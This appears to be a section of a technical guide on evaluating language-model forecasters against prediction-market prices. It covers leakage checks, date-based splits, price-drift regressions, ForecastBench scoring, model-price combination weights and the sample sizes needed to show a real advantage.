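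The recipe from Thinking Machines, written for its training service Tinker, shows how to split the data. It starts with 869 events and a split date of October 20, 2025:

- The 613 events that closed before that date form the training set.
- The 207 events first observed on or after that date form the validation set.
- The 49 events that were open across the boundary are dropped.

All the markets on one event stay on the same side of the split. Every training event closed before the first validation forecast, so no training outcome comes from the validation period. Prices with a seven-day shift could still come from that period, so a developer who adds them would need to drop more events or widen the gap between training and validation.

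The recipe leaves prices out of the prompt and uses the earliest snapshot of each market, when the least was known. It also warns that the model's knowledge cutoff of early 2025 is based on the model's own answers, not on information from its publisher.

However, the prompt includes the time at which the market closed. In the football example this is 21:06:41 on the day of the match, which looks like the time trading actually stopped. This is harmless for a match, but if a market on "Will this happen by June?" closed in April, the answer is almost certainly yes, so it is safer to include the scheduled deadline instead.

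### Six checks in order

The cheapest checks come first, because a failure there makes the later ones hard to interpret.

1. **Scan the inputs for prices.** Search each input for numbers close to the market price and for words such as "odds" and "Polymarket". Levy did this for 1,024 news summaries and found one with the exact price, seven with a close figure and ten with an outdated one. Half of the eight serious cases were in the main experiment, which had 512 questions. The reward on each question could vary by at most 5, so these cases could change the gap between two models' average scores by at most 5 × 4/512, or 0.039. Levy's trained models led Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.2 to 0.3. If the scores come only from the 128 questions that Levy used for validation, and all four cases were among them, the limit is 0.156, which is still below the lead. The scan passes if the largest possible effect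 is smaller than the improvement being reported. If it is larger, remove the passages and run the experiment again. For the Brier score, the largest possible effect is simply the share of affected questions.

2. **Drop near-certain prices.** Afifi and colleagues kept only questions priced between 0.10 and 0.90 at the forecast date. One of Levy's questions asked whether a ceasefire would be broken by July 11, 2025, but the summary and the price both dated from October, when the market stood at 0.006. Levy argues that this is not leakage, because the model and the market had the same information. That is correct, but nothing was left to forecast. The check passes if a model's advantage survives without such questions, and fails if the advantage came mostly from them. Always filter on the price at the forecast date, since filtering on a later price selects questions by how they turned out. A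 model that needs to forecast rare events should keep some low-priced questions, after someone has checked by hand that they were still open.

3. **Split by event and date.** Put all the markets on an event on one side, and leave a gap at least as long as the forward shift. The split passes if no event appears on both sides and the latest date behind any training label comes before the first test forecast. A single exception is a failure, though it may not have changed the score. Levy regrets not separating training and validation questions by date, but reports that in later work this has made no difference.

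4. **Train on shuffled labels.** Reassign the outcomes at random before any code builds the prompts or the split, giving copies of a question the same new outcome. Then train as usual and score the forecasts against the reassigned outcomes, which neither skill nor memory can predict. A pass is an AUC near 0.5 and a Brier score no better than always answering the base rate. With 1,000 independent test questions, half of them yes, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.018, so 0.55 would be a failure. It would mean that the label reaches the prompt through some data field, or that copies of a question are on both sides of the split. This control cannot detect leaked articles or memories, because they give away the real outcome.

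5. **Compare results before and after the knowledge cutoff.** The check passes if the score stays about the same and fails if it gets clearly worse after the cutoff. Later questions may simply be harder, so it helps to compare two models with different cutoffs. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, Li and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.136 for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, and 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data did not. On questions that were new to both, the scores were similar, at 0.23 and 0.21.

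6. **Run the model on unresolved questions.** Nobody can leak an outcome that does not exist yet. The check passes if the live score matches the backtest and fails if it is clearly worse. Chai and colleagues tested their models on 126 Polymarket questions from one week in 2026. If the Brier scores of individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 126 questions has a standard error of 0.018. Detecting an inflation of 0.02 would take about 400 independent questions. Include every question whose deadline falls in the test period, because counting only those that resolve quickly favours yes answers.

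Researchers can also test a model's memory one question at a time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They measured recall as the total probability the model gave to "up" and "down". For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the shares soared after news of a government loan, the model put more than 99.9% on "up". Average recall fell almost to zero for dates right after the model's training data ended.

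Gao and colleagues then had the model predict share returns from news headlines. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the relationship between prediction and return by about a third. The effect disappeared after the cutoff. A developer can run the same test on event questions by giving the model only the question and the date, then checking whether its forecasts are better where recall is strong. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

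### Predicting the next price change

Market prices allow one more test. If prices do not drift predictably, as discussed in the section on turning prices into labels, public information at time t should say almost nothing about how the price will move over the next week. A forecast based on that information should therefore barely predict the move. To measure this, fit a line across many held-out questions:

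m(t + 7) − m(t) = a + c × [f − m(t)] + error,

where f is the forecast made at time t and m(t) is the price at that time. If c is 0, the gap between forecast and price says nothing about the next move. If c is 1, the price moves all the way to the forecast within a week, on average.

A large slope is hard to believe in a busy market. If the price is 0.60, the forecast is 0.70 and c is 0.5, the price should rise five points in a week, and anyone with the model could make 8% before costs.

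Leakage can produce a much smaller slope. Suppose the inputs for 10% of questions contain text from a week later, which lets the model forecast the later price exactly. On the other questions, the forecast typically differs from the price by ten points, for reasons unrelated to the next move. If prices typically move eight points in a week, the slope c is only about 0.07. Distinguishing this from zero would take about 600 independent questions.

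Three harmless causes can also make the slope c positive. Random noise in m(t) affects both sides of the equation, because a price that is too low by chance makes the forecast look high and then tends to recover. If the noise is typically three points and the gap ten, c is 0.09 without any skill or leakage. Measuring the gap with one quote and the price change from another quote a few minutes later avoids this. An outdated price has a similar effect, so the price must be at least as recent as the newest article in the input. A known bias such as the favourite-longshot bias also makes prices drift, and adding m(t) to the equation as a separate term removes most of this effect.

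If the slope is still clearly positive, the model either has real skill or was exposed to later text. The developer can tell which by testing the model on live questions. They record the forecast and the price today, then record the price again seven days later, without waiting for the events to resolve. The live slope should be about the same as in the backtest if the model has skill, and should vanish if the backtest slope came from leakage.

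The developer can also check for leakage by rerunning the backtest with a frozen archive, or without any documents whose dates are uncertain. A large drop in the slope suggests leaked text, but the missing documents may also have held legitimate evidence, so a useful comparison is a run that drops the same number of documents at random. If the slope remains when the model is given no documents, and is steepest where the recall test shows that the model has memorized the outcome, memory is the likely cause.

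When a price drifts towards the forecast, the forecaster may have skilfully noticed a filing that traders took several days to absorb. But even a skilled forecaster can't know which day a minister will suddenly die or what a sealed court ruling says. If the slope comes mainly from price jumps after surprises like these, the developer should read the inputs for those questions first.

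## Testing whether the forecaster adds anything to the price

A model can improve in training and still be less accurate than the market price, which anyone can look up. The last test is therefore whether the model adds anything to the price. This test has to use outcomes, even if the model was trained entirely on prices.

Scoring a model against the market price gives the best score to one that copies the price. Any departure from the price counts as an error, even if it makes the forecast more accurate. Levy's scores against prices therefore can't show whether any of the models beat the market.

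Distance from the price is still useful as an early check, because it can be measured before questions resolve. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents research each question separately, a supervisor agent runs more searches to settle their disagreements, and Platt scaling moves the result away from 50%. On 1,750 questions from open markets, the system's mean squared distance from the price was 0.052 with web search and 0.091 without it, which suggests that search helped. But 0.052 means a typical gap of 23 percentage points, and the distance can't show whether the model or the market was right. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the model scored 0.100 against outcomes and the price scored 0.111, but that difference is too small to show which is more accurate with so few markets.

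### How ForecastBench scores market questions

ForecastBench takes half of its questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. According to conference slides from ForecastBench (2025), it originally scored forecasts on these questions against the crowd's forecast until the question resolved, and against the outcome after that. This rule rewards copying the crowd's forecast, because before resolution a copy is penalized only for how far the crowd has moved since. A model that correctly disagrees with the crowd is penalized for the whole gap between the two forecasts.

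The current tournament leaderboard appears to use only resolved questions for its market score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reproduced the superforecasters' published score from their 57 resolved market questions alone. The market score is based on the forecaster's Brier score minus the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.

Scoring against outcomes removes the reward for agreeing with a wrong price, but copying the price still scores well because prices are accurate. Tournament prompts can include a recent price. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Subtracting the price's score from each model's score does not separate copiers from independent forecasters. Vaticinus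 Research (2026) points out in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* that this takes the same amount from every model that answers the same questions, so the ranking stays the same.

Dominus therefore calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the price in the prompt. It was 70.9 on the leaderboard's scale, where a constant 50% forecast scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Of 273 entries, 204 scored no higher. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would typically have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged.

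Dominus also tested 527 forecasters individually. The market price was significantly more accurate than 442 of them, and none was significantly more accurate than the price after a correction for multiple testing. The comparison slightly disadvantages the forecasters because it uses a price ten days newer than the one in their prompts. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so a forecaster that exactly copied the price in its prompt would also have scored worse than the newer price. Some of the 442 may have improved slightly on the price in their prompts.

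A system from the company Cassi AI and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to demonstrably beating the price, leading it by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, but described the evidence as more consistent with parity than with a lead. A model can therefore match superforecasters without demonstrably beating the price.

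### Results with the price hidden

Afifi and colleagues tested their trained model, its untrained version and four leading general-purpose models on the same 265 Polymarket questions, with and without the market price. With the price, the six models scored between 0.186 and 0.215. The price itself scored 0.189, and none of the models reliably beat it.

Hiding the price worsened the scores of the four general-purpose models by 0.055 to 0.075, and those of the trained and untrained versions by about 0.04. Afifi and colleagues note that these losses are several times as large as any training effect they measured. Showing the price to some models but not others can therefore reverse their ranking.

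Without the price, the trained model scored best among the models at 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 a constant 50% forecast would get, and the other models did worse still. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues excluded those with prices near 0 or 1, but the market scored 0.189, so much better forecasts were possible. On the 104 questions priced between 0.30 and 0.70, the trained model scored 0.274 and the price 0.232. Some of the gap may come from the strict leak filter, which also removed legitimate evidence.

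A model with web access can find the market price even when the prompt leaves it out. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest rate decisions. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the problem is real. Alur and colleagues, like Afifi and colleagues, blocked prediction-market websites to prevent it.

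### Scoring the model and the price side by side

The developer first scores the model and the price on the same questions, using forecasts and prices from the same time. An older price makes the model look better than it is. In the basketball markets that Jia and colleagues studied, the price's Brier score improved from 0.205 a day before the game to 0.200 an hour before. A model that uses news from an hour before the game but is compared with the previous day's price therefore starts with an advantage of 0.005.

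The untrained model in the study by Afifi and colleagues gave no forecast on 21% of questions, and they counted each refusal as a forecast of 50%. A developer who drops such questions instead has to drop them when scoring the price too, so that both are scored on the same questions.

The next step is to split both Brier scores into calibration and discrimination, as described in the first section. If the model trails the price only in calibration, recalibrating it on earlier questions may be enough. Recalibration won't help if the model trails in discrimination, because then it lacks information or uses it poorly.

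Jia and colleagues had nine statistical models predict the outcomes of resolved Polymarket contracts from their trading histories. None beat the latest price on the Brier or log score. One neural network ranked events slightly better than the price did (AUC of 0.827 compared with 0.804), but its calibration error was higher (0.142 compared with 0.078), so its Brier score was worse (0.173 compared with 0.162). The test covered only 18 markets, each at three points in time, and the 95% range for the price's Brier score ran from 0.10 to 0.23. The study therefore shows that the price is hard to beat with little training data, but the test was too small to rank the models.

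Calibration errors are noisy in small tests. Training lowered the calibration error of Afifi and colleagues' model from 0.185 to 0.128. With 265 questions in ten bins, even perfectly calibrated forecasts would have an error of about 0.07 by chance.

Mixing questions on different subjects can also distort the split. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the usual ways of splitting the score assume repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. If 10% of the political questions resolve yes and 50% of the sports questions do, a model can improve its discrimination score just by forecasting each subject's average rate. Splitting the score separately for each subject avoids this.

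Third, the developer measures the correlation between the forecasts and the price. If the model can see the price, a value near 1, like GPT-4.5's, suggests copying. If the price is hidden, a high value may only mean that the model and the traders read the same news. A low value, such as the merger model's 0.36, means the forecasts may contain information that the price lacks, but it doesn't prove they do, since random forecasts would have a correlation of about zero.

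### Combining the model with the price

A more direct test is to mix the two forecasts and see whether the model keeps any weight. Write f for the model's forecast and v for its weight, so that the combined forecast is (1 − v)m + vf. If the model's Brier score is B_f, the price's is B_m and the mean squared gap between the two forecasts is D, the combination scores

(1 − v)B_m + vB_f − vD(1 − v).

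This is lowest when

v = 1/2 − (B_f − B_m)/(2D).

If the model and the price are equally accurate, each gets half the weight. The model's weight reaches zero only when its score is worse than the price's by D. We should expect a gap of that size if the price is well calibrated and already reflects everything in the forecast. A model that scores worse than the price, but by less than D, can therefore still improve on the price when the two are combined.

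Alur and colleagues fitted such weights on two sets of questions. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Questions | Model | Price | Combination | Weight on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 from busy prediction markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |

In the first row, the price is more accurate than the model, but the combination is more accurate than either. In the formula, a weight of 0.33 implies that D is about 0.045, a typical gap of 21 points. Putting that value of D back into the formula gives 0.106, the score that Alur and colleagues report.

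The second row is weaker evidence. Its score of 0.075 matches that of the version of the system that was given the price, while the version that wasn't given the price scored 0.085, so the model's weight probably includes some of the price's contribution. Some of the 76 questions may also have lacked an outcome, since a year later Dominus counted only 57 resolved market questions from that round.

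A developer should fit the weights on earlier questions and compute the score on later ones. Alur and colleagues left out one question at a time. Their 1,610 questions came from 322 markets at five dates each, so the fit for each left-out question still included four questions from the same market, with the same outcome. This probably does little harm when there is only one weight to fit, but a developer who also fits separate weights by subject or time to closing could easily overfit.

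A model can get a positive weight without adding new information. If the market's prices are too close to 50%, any forecaster that gives more extreme probabilities will get some weight because it corrects them. The developer should therefore recalibrate the price on earlier questions first, then check whether adding the model still improves the score. Alur and colleagues compared their combination only with the raw price.

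Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, ran a related test on 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It measured how much the log score improves when the model's forecast is added to a statistical fit that already includes the price. The average gain was about 0.001, roughly the value of learning that an event priced at 50% has a 52% chance. Newer models did no better than older ones. Adding superforecasters' forecasts gained about 0.09, equivalent to learning that the chance is 71%, but that figure comes from a single round with 56 market questions.

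This seems to conflict with the weight of 0.33 for the Bridgewater system, but most of the forecasts Vaticinus Research analysed came from models with simple prompts and no search tools of their own. Systems that did their own research appeared to add slightly more, although the evidence was fragile.

Combination weights are also a poor way to rank models. When Vaticinus Research split the questions randomly in half and ranked the models on each half, the rankings by weight had a reliability of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. The weight is better for testing whether one model adds anything to the price, and only with plenty of data.

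### Early markets and uncertain prices

The model may deserve more weight at some points in a market's life than at others. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) had ten leading models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing, with the price hidden. It measured skill as 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the price's, so a positive number means the model was more accurate than the price.

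With web search, four of the ten models beat the price just after opening, led by Claude Opus 4.5 with a skill of +0.17. Just before closing, every model's skill was below −0.7. That figure exaggerates the gap, because skill depends on the ratio of the two scores, and the price is so accurate by then that a small difference makes a large ratio. For example, if the price scores 0.020 and the model 0.036, the skill is −0.8 although the scores differ by only 0.016.

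Models also did best when the market was undecided. Seven of the ten beat prices between 40% and 60%, and none beat prices below 10% or above 90%. When Claude's forecast differed from the market price by more than 20 points, it was closer to the outcome 81% of the time if the market was undecided and 20% of the time if the market was confident.

Afifi and colleagues found the opposite. On their questions priced between 0.30 and 0.70, the same Claude model scored worse than the price (0.281 against 0.232, a skill of −0.21). The two studies used different exchanges, dates and safeguards against leakage. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri relied on a date filter, which often lets later information through, while Afifi and colleagues also checked each result. Leaked search results can't explain everything, because GPT-5.2 beat the opening prices by more without search (+0.13) than with it (+0.09).

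*TimeSeek* tested averages of two models but not averages of a model and the price. The best pair had an overall skill of −0.04, better than Claude's −0.07 but still behind the market. The size of each model's errors correlated at only 0.19 to 0.41 with the size of the market's errors, so combining a model with the price could help. But the model with the lowest correlation, Intellect-3, was also among the least accurate. These figures are all point estimates without error ranges, so they can guide the search for a useful weight but can't establish one.

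### How many questions the test needs

The developer should subtract the price's score from the model's on each question, then study the average of those differences. Comparing two separate averages is much less precise, because hard questions raise both scores.

Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, which roughly fits forecasts that are ten points from the price on events near 50%. With 265 questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.10/√265, or about 0.006. The same calculation applies when comparing two models. In the study by Afifi and colleagues, the trained model led Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.002, a third of that standard error, so the lead could easily be chance. The market led the trained model by 0.065, more than ten standard errors.

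For a gap of 0.002 to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to fall to 0.001. That takes (0.10/0.001)², or 10,000 questions.

The real standard deviation can be much larger, so the developer should calculate it from the data. In the larger test by Alur and colleagues, the price beat the model by 0.015 on 1,610 questions, with a p-value of 0.057. This implies a standard error of at least 0.008, compared with the 0.0025 that a standard deviation of 0.10 would give. The standard error was larger partly because the forecasts were typically 21 points from the price instead of ten.

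Several questions on the same event provide less information than the same number of separate events. If each event has k questions and the score differences within an event have a correlation of r, then n questions are worth only

n/[1 + (k − 1)r]

independent ones. With five questions per event and a correlation of 0.5, 265 questions are worth 88, the standard error rises from 0.006 to 0.011, and detecting a gap of 0.002 takes 30,000 questions instead of 10,000.

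The same problem could affect the weight of 0.33 on the Bridgewater model. If its 95% range treats the five dates from each market as independent, a correlation of about 0.4 between them would widen the range enough to include zero. To account for this correlation, the developer can estimate the error by resampling whole events instead of single questions, as Jia and colleagues did with markets.

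Testing many versions of a model also produces false positives. If 40 versions are all exactly as accurate as the price, on average one of them will appear significantly better at the usual 95% level. The developer should choose one version using earlier questions and test only that one on later questions.

A live test on unresolved questions, which Paleka and colleagues call the gold standard, is slow. At 200 independent events a month, collecting 10,000 would take more than four years, so a live test can usually confirm only leads much larger than those that require 10,000 events. Confirming a lead of 0.02 would take about 100 events if the standard deviation is 0.10, and about 400 if it is 0.20.
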